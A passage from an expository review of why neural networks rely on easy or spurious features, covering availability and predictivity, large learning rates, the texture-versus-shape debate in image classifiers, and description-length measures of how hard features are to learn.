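The first feature's extra availability makes up for its lower predictivity at 3 but not at 1.5. The rule amounts to comparing a₁μ₁ with a₂μ₂, so a feature with half the other's μ needs more than twice the other's availability to win.

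### What the theorem leaves out

The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it relies on several approximations. The theorem assumes that the network has one hidden layer of unlimited width and that the noise within each class is close to zero. A quadratic curve also replaces the exact ReLU kernel, giving, for example, 1.06 where the true value is 1 and 0.27 where it is 0.32.

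The last assumption, that there is no noise, is the most troublesome. Without noise, each class shrinks to a single point and both features predict every label, whatever their values of μ, so the features are perfectly confounded again. In this limit, the linear network's weights are in the ratio a₁μ₁ to a₂μ₂, as in the two-input model, so it follows the larger feature on conflict items. It counts as unbiased under the theorem only because the sensitivity measure tests for a changing mix of patterns. The linear models in the experiments were nearly unbiased because the best weights are unique, not because of the theorem.

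Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting models with the exact ReLU kernel to 50 training examples, and the directions of the bias followed the same trend. However, each feature's mean was at least ten standard deviations from the boundary in this check, so both features still predicted practically every label. The theorem plausibly explains why nonlinear units matter, but the evidence that availability can outweigh a real difference in predictivity comes from the trained networks.

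### Eigenfunctions when the noise is kept

Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of small noise, and their analysis of linear networks doesn't need it. They treat the training data as a set of clusters. Most examples belong to large clusters in which the distractor agrees with the label, and the conflict items form small ones. In the simplest case, the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from zero. If a cluster contains a share π of the data and the average noise variance is S, then

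eigenvalue = S + π

final weight, apart from its sign = π / (S + π)

The eigenvalue sets how quickly the network learns the direction of that cluster, and the weight measures how strongly the trained network uses it. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%:

| Noise variance | Eigenvalues, large and small cluster | Final weights, large and small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46 and 0.06 | 0.98 and 0.83 |
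| 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.47 and 0.09 |

With little noise, the network learns the large cluster's direction nearly eight times as fast but finally uses both almost equally. With more noise, the speeds differ by less than a factor of two, but the final weights differ by a factor of five. So even in a linear network, how fast the network learns a direction does not determine how strongly it relies on that direction. The final weights also minimize squared error on that training set, so under Hermann and colleagues' score they would count as justified reliance rather than bias.

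Cross-entropy favours wide gaps, and one remedy is to penalise large outputs so that the network stops widening the gap. The same analysis by Lim and colleagues proved that as this penalty grows, a linear network's weights approach the same proportions as under squared error. Those proportions still favour the large clusters, so the tendency towards wide gaps can't be the only cause of reliance on distractors.

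### Measuring availability in real networks

Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in ordinary networks:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here g is the list of +1 and −1 labels that a feature would assign to a sample of training pictures, and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of those pictures. The score is high when training on one picture mostly affects other pictures that the feature gives the same label. The score doesn't use the network's final answers, so it could in principle avoid the circularity of judging how easy a feature is to learn by how much the network relies on it.

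Some of the results are encouraging because the networks' reliance on a feature changed with its availability. In one task, the distractor was a small patch in the corner of a digit image, and enlarging it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised its availability. In another, most cats were dark and most dogs were light. For a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, a label that counted only dark cats as cats was more available than the true label both early and late in training. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, the true label was more available.

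The evidence from Waterbirds and CelebA is weaker. The researchers chose the competing label based on the network's predictions on test images, which makes the argument circular again. For Waterbirds, this label classed an image as "waterbird" only if it showed a waterbird over water. Under cross-entropy, its availability was on average 0.015 higher than the true label's, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs.

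The measure also fails to separate availability from predictivity, since a distractor's score rose when the researchers made it agree with the label more often. The measure was also wrong in one test, where the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network's predictions on the test set matched the background better than the bird, but the bird label had the higher availability score. This was because the network had first learned to call every picture a landbird, the more common class, and the bird labels happened to be closer to that answer than the background labels were. When there are several distractors, the score can miss one that the network learns later but relies on more.

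### Larger learning rates

The same network trained on the same data can rely on a distractor much more or less depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues show this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). In most of their datasets, the target predicted every training label and an easier distractor predicted 90% or 97.5% of them. The researchers trained the networks until they classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data in which the distractor was uninformative. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

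The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy, in per cent, over the learning rates the researchers tried. They stopped raising the rate when training broke down.

| Target | Distractor | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Digit | Colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Dim digit | Bright digit beside it | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
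| Photograph | Digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Long parity | Short parity | Fully connected | 55.3 | 85.7 |

According to the researchers, the network already follows the distractor early in training and gets the conflict items wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it makes these mistakes with high confidence. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a confident mistake grows in proportion to the output, while the loss on a confident correct answer shrinks exponentially.

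Suppose 2.5% of the examples are conflict items, and the network favours the distractor's answer by a margin of k on every example. Each conflict item then has a loss of log(1 + eᵏ), and every other example has a loss of log(1 + e⁻ᵏ). At k = 1, the conflict items account for about 10% of the total loss. At k = 5, they account for 95%, so the network is in effect training mostly on them, and they push it away from the distractor.

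Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the training loss that came from conflict items. This correlation fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Other training settings have a similar effect. On coloured digits, ResNet-18 reached 92.2% at the best learning rate, 91.8% with a loss that gives more weight to hard examples, and 91.2% with more momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Part of the case for large learning rates is that they worked consistently across datasets and also produced networks that were easier to compress.

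If this explanation is right, large learning rates can't help in the same way on a confounded training set, because it has no conflict items to dominate the loss. That would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that changing the optimiser made no difference when the simple feature predicted every label.

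## The dispute over texture and shape in image classifiers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that the convolutional networks (CNNs) of the time recognised objects mostly by texture, meaning repeating surface patterns such as fur. This is the best-known claim about which features image classifiers prefer, and it concerns networks trained on ordinary photographs, where nobody controls how well each feature predicts the label. CNNs slide small filters over a picture and combine the results layer by layer. Until the late 2010s, a common view was that they recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

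### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave this image a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant".

The researchers started with 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,200 images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The percentages below count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

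| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures chose shape 81% of the time. The same architecture could therefore learn to prefer either texture or shape, and they concluded that the preference for texture came from ImageNet.

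Geirhos et al. suggested that a network has little need to learn shapes if textures are enough to classify the images, and that textures may be easier to learn. They had good evidence for the first part. A variant of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones. They did not separately measure how easy textures and shapes are to learn.

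### Cropping, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured whether shape or texture is easier for a network to learn. They trained some networks to name the shape in a set of images and others to name the texture in the same images, and compared how much data and training each task took. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter (the texture) form one large letter (the shape). AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

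Letters made of smaller letters are very different from cat shapes and fur textures, so this result doesn't settle which feature is easier to learn in photographs. But it is evidence against the idea that texture is generally easier for convolutional networks to learn.

The researchers looked for the cause in data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Standard practice was to cut out a random region, sometimes as little as 8% of the picture, and enlarge it. When the picture shows an animal, such a crop often loses the outline but keeps the fur, which makes shape less predictive. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's share of shape decisions from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the three other architectures also relied more on shape.

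They then added alterations that disturb texture. Each row below includes all the changes above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Share of shape decisions | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
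| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Changes to the architecture generally had smaller effects. The share of shape decisions was 20.2% in a network that used attention, the operation that transformers use, and 23.2% in a matching convolutional network. In three networks modelled on the primate visual system, the share ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%.

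Shape also remained decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, although the network usually classified conflict images by texture. Probes on that layer identified the shape in 77.9% of these images and the texture in 65.6%.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

For several years, most researchers considered the texture preference established. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer carries over colour and bits of outline along with the texture. It also applies the texture to the background, so texture covers more of the picture than the object does. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

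The point about the background is plausible because Wolff and Wolff found that networks tend to follow whichever feature covers more pixels. It also has some support from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which networks preferred texture less strongly when the texture was confined to the inside of a silhouette. However, Geirhos and colleagues warn that those images don't separate shape from texture cleanly.

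Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict altogether. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one feature at a time:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
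- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The twenty participants chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
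| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with a network that only counts textures. Each square in a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture, so such a network should lose little accuracy when the squares move. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

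Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also creates sharp edges between the squares. To test the effect of the edges alone, the researchers drew them onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54% on these pictures and 7% on shuffled ones. The edges therefore lowered the score considerably, but they can't account for the whole drop.

Better training raised the same architecture's score from 28% to 62%. Modern training methods often erase parts of pictures or paste pieces of different pictures together, so some of this gain may come from training on broken-up images. Newer training did not help every architecture, as EfficientNet scored 24%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, came closest to people.

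### Two replies

The size of a drop in accuracy depends on both how much the network relies on the altered feature and how much useful information the alteration removes. Burgert and colleagues' checks suggest that the alterations were unequal. Shuffling reduced their index of shape to 18% of its original value, while smoothing reduced their index of texture to 52%. The two indices measure different things, but nothing in the method ensures that the alterations are equally severe.

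*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* proposes a common scale. It describes every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, without using the networks under test, and calculates

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

The researchers compared blur, which weakens texture, with warping, which distorts shape. They measured the damage from each change, with 0 meaning that the categories remained as separate as before. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

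The matching may not have caused the reversal, however. The reply also replaced both alterations, using warping instead of shuffling and ordinary blur instead of a filter that keeps edges. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. Ordinary blur also softens contours, so some of that loss may come from lost shape information. The scale also depends on the chosen measurements, which may miss information that a network uses.

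Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the original conflict images. When they asked people to identify the textures in them, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to reporting only the ratio of shape to texture decisions, because a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that manages 80% and 20%. When they reduced the numerical precision of trained ResNets, for example, the original test showed a growing preference for shape, even though their own test showed the networks getting worse at recognising both shape and texture.

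Hermann and colleagues also reported the shape and texture figures separately, so this objection doesn't undermine their augmentation results. After all the changes, their ResNet-50 named the shape more than three times as often as before, so its higher ratio didn't come only from failing to recognise textures.

Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses cleaner pictures of shapes, such as hourglasses, and of textures, such as brain coral. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first among all its labels, ½ if it ranks it second, and so on. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But the researchers chose categories that people and networks could recognise easily, and made the shape and texture sets about equally recognisable, so a result near one half partly reflects the design. The new test also measures how well a network recognises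 each feature in isolation, not which one it follows when they conflict.

Researchers still use both approaches. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports conflict scores for nine versions of ResNet-34 alongside tests with shuffled and rotated patches.

### How a network can prefer texture but depend on shape

A small invented example shows that a network can follow one of two features when forced to choose between them, yet lose more accuracy when the other is suppressed.

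Suppose a network adds up points of evidence for each label. In ten photographs, shape always gives 2 points to the right label. Texture gives it 3 points in six photographs and none in the other four, which show objects with plain surfaces. If a researcher makes conflict images from the six informative textures, the network chooses the texture's label every time, by 3 points to 2. Yet removing texture from the photographs does not lower accuracy, because shape is enough to classify all ten. Removing shape leaves the network with no evidence in four, and accuracy falls to 60% if it gets those wrong.

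This network classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict, but it also depends on shape. Geirhos and colleagues, too, used only textures that their networks classified correctly. This made the conflicts easier to interpret but excluded objects that are hard to identify by texture.

Suppression can also miss a preference entirely. If texture gave 3 points in all ten photographs, removing either feature would not lower accuracy, but the classifier would still follow texture whenever the two features conflicted. This is the situation in a confounded training set.

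### Medical, aerial and infrared images

The features a network depends on also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic recipe on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. On the photographs, disrupting local shape hurt performance the most. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, while the aerial and satellite classifiers were the most sensitive to texture. Even within ImageNet, some classes, including corn, zebras and stone walls, were exceptions to the general reliance on local shape.

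*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same slices of prostate tissue. The researchers scanned the slices at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained them with the usual dyes and photographed them in colour. They trained ResNet-50s on one kind of image or the other to detect whether each small region contained a tumour.

The infrared classifiers reached 76.4% accuracy on new patients, and the stained-tissue classifiers reached 83.9%. But the infrared images did contain the necessary information. When another network converted them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on the imitations reached 83.2%.

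The researchers then disturbed colour, shape and texture separately and measured how much the classifiers' predictions changed. For infrared images, colour (the pattern of absorption across the ten wavelengths) accounted for 79% of the total change, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. In the stained-tissue classifiers, each feature accounted for more than 20%.

Another test replaced each region with its average colour and trained new classifiers on the result. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on infrared images and by more than 20 points on stained tissue. The ordinary infrared classifiers had apparently gained almost nothing from spatial information.

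Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. Infrared colour is easy to learn and correctly classified 82.6% of the training images by itself, so there was little pressure to learn structure. The colours of stained tissue are just as easy to access but predict the label less well, so classifiers trained on stained tissue had to learn more than colour.

Results from single wavelengths fit this account. The more useful a wavelength was as a colour signal, the less its classifier responded to fine spatial detail. But wavelengths may also differ in how much spatial information they carry. The comparison also mainly varies how well colour predicts the label, so it shows the effect of predictivity more clearly than the effect of ease of learning.

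### Why photographs cannot isolate ease of learning

The forced choice is the more relevant of the two measurements to feature-level bias, because it has the same form as Dasgupta and colleagues' test. But their test also requires a training set in which both features predict the label equally well, and nobody has arranged ImageNet so that texture and shape do.

Figures from Geirhos and colleagues roughly indicate how predictive texture and shape are. A network limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 86.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. A full ResNet-50 trained and tested on stylised pictures, where it had to use shape, did so for 79.0%. Both estimates are imperfect, since small patches contain some shape and style transfer can damage outlines. Still, networks may have preferred texture because it predicted ImageNet's labels better, even if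 it was no easier to learn.

Suppressing a feature gives similarly ambiguous results. If accuracy falls sharply when local shape is suppressed, local shape may have been easy for the network to learn, or many photographs may contain no other good clue to the label.

The evidence on whether texture or shape is easier to learn comes from experiments that control the labels, such as those with Navon figures and those with Hermann and Lampinen's artificial pictures. Neither set of experiments suggests that texture is easier.

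## Measuring ease of learning in bits

Counting the pieces of a decision boundary works only for simple synthetic features, but counting bits works for any feature that can label a dataset, including features of photographs and sentences. A network needs only a few labelled examples to learn an easy feature, and it then predicts the remaining labels well. Prequential coding, a method from information theory, measures in bits how poorly the network predicts each new label and adds up the results, so an easy feature has a low total.

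### Sending labels block by block

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both of them have a model that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs

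−log₂ p bits

A label takes 1 bit to encode if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 0.014 bits if the model gave it 99%. Labels take many more bits when the model is confidently wrong, such as 6.6 bits for a label it gave only 1%.

Alice and Bob don't start with a trained model. They agree on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the network, at 1 bit each if there are two possible labels.
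2. Alice and Bob each train the network on that block, which gives them identical weights.
3. Alice uses the trained network to send the next block, paying −log₂ p for each label.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until the last block.

The sum of these code lengths is the prequential code length. The table shows the calculation for two invented features that each label the same 800 examples.

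| Labels sent | Easy feature, bits per label | Easy feature, bits for the block | Hard feature, bits per label | Hard feature, bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Total | | 134 | | 390 |

Suppose that after training on all 800 examples, the network predicts new labels equally well for either feature, at 0.01 bits per label. Its final accuracy would then not show which feature was easier to learn, but the hard one takes nearly three times as many bits.

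Voita and Titov trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They trained others on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech. On the lowest layer, the probes were 93.7% accurate on the real task and 96.3% on the random one, since a large probe can memorise which word has which tag. Measured in bits, however, the real task was easier, since its labels took 173 kilobits (thousands of bits) to encode and the random ones took 302.

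A network with a huge number of weights can still be used to describe data briefly, because Alice never sends the weights. Bob can reproduce them by training. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) report that sending the weights of one digit classifier at 32 bits each would take more than 8,600 kilobits. They found that the 60,000 training labels of the MNIST digits take 199 kilobits to send without learning and only 4.10 kilobits with prequential coding.

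### Bits for the labels and bits for the model

Part of the prequential cost would remain even if Bob had the finished model from the start, because the finished model is not always certain of the label. Subtracting that part leaves an estimate of the description length of the model itself:

model's own bits ≈ prequential cost − cost of the same labels under the finished model

In the invented example, each finished model needs 8 bits to encode the 800 labels. Subtracting these from the total code length leaves 126 bits for the easy feature's model and 382 for the hard feature's. Each remainder equals the area between the loss curve and its final level when loss is plotted against the number of examples.

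The subtraction is a shortcut, since the bits Alice sends encode only labels, not weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justify it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a precise sense that depends on the training algorithm. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the model's size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends the subtraction only as a starting point for crude estimates.

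The number of bits also depends on the learning algorithm. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the information in a dataset relative to that algorithm, so one network can need far more bits than another to learn the same feature. This helps in studying feature-level bias, because the measure could capture a difference like the one between the LSTM and GPT-3 on film reviews.

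### Predicting reliance from the ratio of two costs

Language models posed a puzzle that these costs helped to explain. Probes could decode rich grammatical information from BERT, an early language model, with high accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning, BERT would judge that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, suspected that the grammatical feature was decodable but cost more to learn than the shallow one. They compared the two features in each pair by

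cost ratio = distractor's cost / target's cost

The ratio expresses the simplicity gap as a quotient instead of a difference, and a value above 1 means that the target is easier. The number of bits for each feature comes from training all the model's weights on one feature at a time, so it reflects both the starting weights and the fine-tuning procedure.

The first experiment used strings of ten numbers chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000. The distractor was always the presence of the number 2. The researchers trained an LSTM from scratch on 200,000 strings, half with both the target and the distractor and half with neither. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the strings with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the target and so had the negative label.

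| Target | Target's cost (kilobits) | Distractor's cost (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| Has a repeated number somewhere | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

The LSTM learned "contains a 1" without errors once 0.1% of the training set, or 200 strings, contradicted the distractor. It failed to learn "first equals last" even with a large share of counterexamples.

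Two problems limit what this contrast shows. First, the LSTM may have failed because it could hardly learn the target, whatever the distractor was. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any learning takes 200 kilobits, so at 397.64 kilobits the LSTM needed about twice as many bits as with no learning. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: networks trained on the small early blocks made confident mistakes on the blocks that followed. Second, the experiment has no values between 0.29 and 175.74 kilobits, so it doesn't show how reliance changes with a moderate gap.

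### Twenty grammar datasets

English sentences gave a better spread of learning difficulty. The task was to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with one of three grammar rules as the target feature. The first requires a verb to agree with its subject. The second restricts words like "ever", which fit in "no girl ever played" but not in "a girl ever played". The third lets a verb such as "recognized" go without its object after "what" but not after "that".

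The distractors were simpler properties, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of a certain word. In one dataset, the noun just before the verb was singular in every grammatical sentence, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A counterexample kept the singular "lawyer" but had the wrong verb form, "wounds". The researchers combined rules, distractors and simpler or harder sentence patterns to make 20 datasets, each with 2,000 sentences before they added counterexamples.

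The experiments tested five models. Four were transformers pretrained on large amounts of text: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. The fifth was an LSTM in which only the initial word vectors, taken from GloVe, were pretrained.

The target feature was sometimes easier to learn than the distractor and sometimes harder. For BERT, one version of the agreement rule took 113 bits to learn, while its distractor, agreement with the nearest noun, took 305. In a dataset that paired the rule about missing objects with sentence length, the rule took 443 bits and length only 28. When the target was easier, the transformers used it even after training on a confounded set, which contains no counterexamples. When it was harder, they needed more counterexamples before they stopped relying on the distractor.

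The researchers summarised each dataset in one number by averaging the model's F-score, an accuracy measure that is 1 for perfect answers, over all the test groups and all the shares of counterexamples. The table gives the rank correlation between that average and several measures of how hard the features are to learn. A correlation of 1 means the datasets fall in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the order is reversed.

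| Model | Cost ratio | Distractor's cost minus target's | Target's cost alone | Distractor's cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.96 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| T5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | −0.91 | 0.04 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

The correlations with the ratio and the difference were statistically significant for all four transformers. They were not significant for the LSTM, but it could learn only 11 of the 20 pairs, and most of those required the maximum share of counterexamples. Probe accuracy had no predictive power in Lovering and colleagues' results. The transformers could detect nearly every feature accurately when trained on it alone, so accuracy could not rank the features as the measure in bits did.

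T5 fits the account less well. Its results followed the number of bits needed to learn the target feature more closely than either comparison of that number with the competing feature's. This suggests that T5's results depended mainly on whether it could learn the target, regardless of the competing feature. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had trouble training T5 in its usual text-to-text form and gave it a new classification layer.

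The RoBERTa results are better evidence for a relative measure of ease of learning. RoBERTa's targets took between 8 and 21 bits to learn, compared with 93 to 443 for BERT's, but the two models performed about equally well. Most of RoBERTa's distractors also took fewer bits, so its targets' advantage over them was not much greater than in BERT.

This is among the best evidence that ease of learning predicts reliance, because the researchers measured how hard each feature was to learn separately from testing which one the model used. But it is still a correlation, as they point out, and nobody made a target feature easier to learn and then checked whether the same model came to prefer it. The 20 datasets also share three grammatical rules, so they amount to fewer than 20 independent tests.

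Another weakness is that no training or test sentence had the target without the distractor, which leaves the same kind of gap as partial exposure. A model that called a sentence grammatical only when both features were present would therefore have got a perfect score. For some rules, sentences with the target but not the distractor are impossible to write, since a correct use of "ever" needs a word such as "no".

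### More pre-training before the contest

If pretraining makes grammar easier to learn, more pretraining should shift a model's preference towards grammar. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 confounded tasks that paired a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the".

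Without counterexamples, only the public version showed a consistent preference for grammar, though it still often followed the surface feature. The billion-word version switched to grammar when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples were counterexamples. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word versions needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the smallest never fully switched.

Most versions could learn most of the grammatical features well when there was no distractor, so the later training did more than teach them to recognise grammar. A drop in the number of bits needed to learn these features would explain this, but Warstadt and colleagues measured accuracy, not bits. The models' bias also depended on which features were paired. For example, they rarely used sentence length instead of grammar, but they had a strong bias towards classifying by title case.

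### Why the winner can depend on the size of the training set

The same fine-tuning task can favour different features at different sizes of training set. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict where the change happens by treating training as a choice between candidate models, one for each feature. The winner is the one with the lowest

total cost = model's own bits + N × excess bits per label

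Here N is the number of training examples, and the excess is how many more bits per label the model needs than the best possible predictor. The number of bits needed to describe the model is fixed, while the excess adds up with every example. As N grows, the preferred model therefore shifts from a simple one that predicts fairly well to one that predicts better.

Suppose that the distractor's model has 1,000 bits of its own and an excess of 0.5 bits per label, and the target's has 5,000 bits and an excess of 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the distractor's total is 1,500 bits and the target's 5,100. With 50,000 examples, the totals are 26,000 and 10,000, so the target wins. They are equal when

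1,000 + 0.5N = 5,000 + 0.1N

which gives N = 10,000. In general,

switching point = difference in own bits / difference in excess bits per label

The numerator of this fraction is the simplicity gap in bits, and the denominator depends on how much better the target predicts the label than the distractor does. If the target is always right, a distractor with predictivity q has an excess of −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The next table keeps the gap at 4,000 bits and varies only the distractor's predictivity.

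| Distractor's predictivity | Excess bits per label | Switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 4,900 examples |
| 90% | 0.47 | 8,500 examples |
| 99% | 0.08 | 49,500 examples |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

The last row shows the result for a confounded training set, which is consistent with the behavior of the networks that ignored photographs of cars and trucks. The steep rise towards 100% also resembles how an easy parity delays the learning of a harder one, although that delay was in training time and occurred with unlimited data.

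The formula can account for pre-training. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model has already learned part of what the target requires, so the target needs fewer bits and the switching point moves to a smaller training set. Warstadt and colleagues' results are at least consistent with this.

### The coloured-digit test

To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit was the target and its colour was the distractor. In one group of pictures, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red. In the other group, the colours were swapped. When 75% of the pictures came from the first group, a classifier that used only colour was right 75% of the time.

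The researchers estimated how many bits each feature takes to learn by training networks on pictures in which they had shuffled everything else, so that only that feature predicted the label. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, because a network can learn the rough outlines of digits before it learns the details. They then used the total number of bits to predict the point at which a classifier switches from one feature to another.

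To find the observed switching point, they trained new networks on ordinary coloured digits, with training sets of many different sizes. They trained each network until the loss stopped improving, which avoided the problem in the parity experiments, where larger training sets needed more steps. Then they shuffled the colours across the test pictures and recorded how far accuracy fell, and did the same with the digits. The switching point was the training-set size at which shuffling the digits began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours did.

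Across all settings, including the watermarked pictures described below, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. When colour predicted the label less well, the network switched from colour to the digit at a smaller training-set size, as the formula implies.

### When more data favours the distractor

The formula has no term for which feature people intend the network to use, so if the distractor is the more complex feature and also the better predictor, a larger training set should move the network away from the target.

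Marty and colleagues built this case by changing the same pictures in three ways. They made the two groups equal in size, so colour alone no longer predicted the label. They flipped 15% of the labels before choosing the colours, so the digit agreed with the label only 85% of the time. They also replaced the last column of pixels with a watermark, one of 50 random patterns for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which group a picture came from. Group and colour together always gave the label, which makes the distractor a kind of XOR.

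The network relied mainly on the digit when the training set was of intermediate size, and switched to the watermark and colour when the set was larger. The switch required a larger training set when there were more patterns to memorise. A classifier trained on the larger sets would therefore fail on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks.

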